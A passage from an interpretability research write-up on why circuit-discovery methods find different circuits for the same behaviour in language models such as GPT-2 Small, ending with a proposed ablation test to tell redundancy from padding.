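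Another view is that the variation between runs reflects real redundancy in the model. Backup heads are well documented. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found heads that take over when the main name mover heads are ablated. The stronger the evidence for backups, the less we can treat a minimal circuit as a full list of the components the model uses. But low overlap between circuits is poor evidence of redundancy by itself, because edges that contribute nothing also vary from run to run.

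The remaining view is that circuits seem to differ because they are compared at too fine a level. The two low-overlap IOI circuits had an IoU of 4.1% for edges and 64% for nodes. The node overlap is weak evidence that they use the same components with different wiring, because each circuit used about 70% of the nodes, and random sets of that size would have a node IoU of 54%. Comparing nodes can hide differences as easily as comparing edges can exaggerate them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the edges common to all conditions were 12% to 62% accurate by themselves, but 51% to 99% accurate if every other edge leaving the same components also stayed open.

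The evidence fits a mixture of a fairly stable core, some real substitutes, and many edges that the search could have left out. Their proportions are unknown and probably depend as much on the replacement values and the training target as on the model.

### Hindsight bias in components

Inferring that a model ignores head B because its answer survives B's removal is hindsight bias, applied to components instead of words. The full model computes B's signal on every prompt and cannot skip it when A alone would be enough. Similarly, in the three-edge circuit, one head that counts names happens to give the right answers across the whole dataset, just as a single 8 did in the digit task.

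DiffMask's shared rule for predicting gates, which worked for inputs, would only partly solve the problem for heads. The rule protects the 8s because a different 8 is superfluous in each sequence. Head B is superfluous on every prompt, so a shared rule can learn to always close its gate, and the bias returns. Predicted gates could still help with heads that are backups on some prompts and essential on others, because a fixed mask has to treat such a head the same way on every prompt.

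For constant duplicates, the objective has to change. It could reward necessity, as DiscoGP's does, or researchers could take the union of the circuits from several runs and test which parts the model uses. The testing would be most of the work, since a union of 20 IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* had 6,560 edges.

### What would settle it

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show whether a model has independent routes. For two faithful circuits with little overlap, C and D, researchers could leave their shared edges alone and remove the others from the full model:

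| Remove edges only in C | Remove edges only in D | Remove both sets | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | Behaviour lost | The sets can replace each other |
| No effect | No effect | No effect | The differing edges are padding, or there are further routes |
| Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | The model needs both sets, and each circuit leaves some of it out |

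The removed edges should take counterfactual activations, because zeroing a thousand edges could break the model for unrelated reasons. Removing random sets of edges with the same size and layer distribution would show how much damage to expect from removal alone. Before comparing the circuits, researchers should also prune each one until removing any other edge would reduce faithfulness, because otherwise they will mostly be comparing unnecessary edges.

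One could calibrate the test on a trained model with a planted pair of duplicate heads. Learning the mask with many different seeds should select one duplicate in about half the runs and the other in the rest, and the ablations should then produce the first row of the table. If they do, the same procedure could be applied to Edge Pruning's 12 IOI circuits, which match in sparsity and faithfulness but differ in up to a third of their edges.
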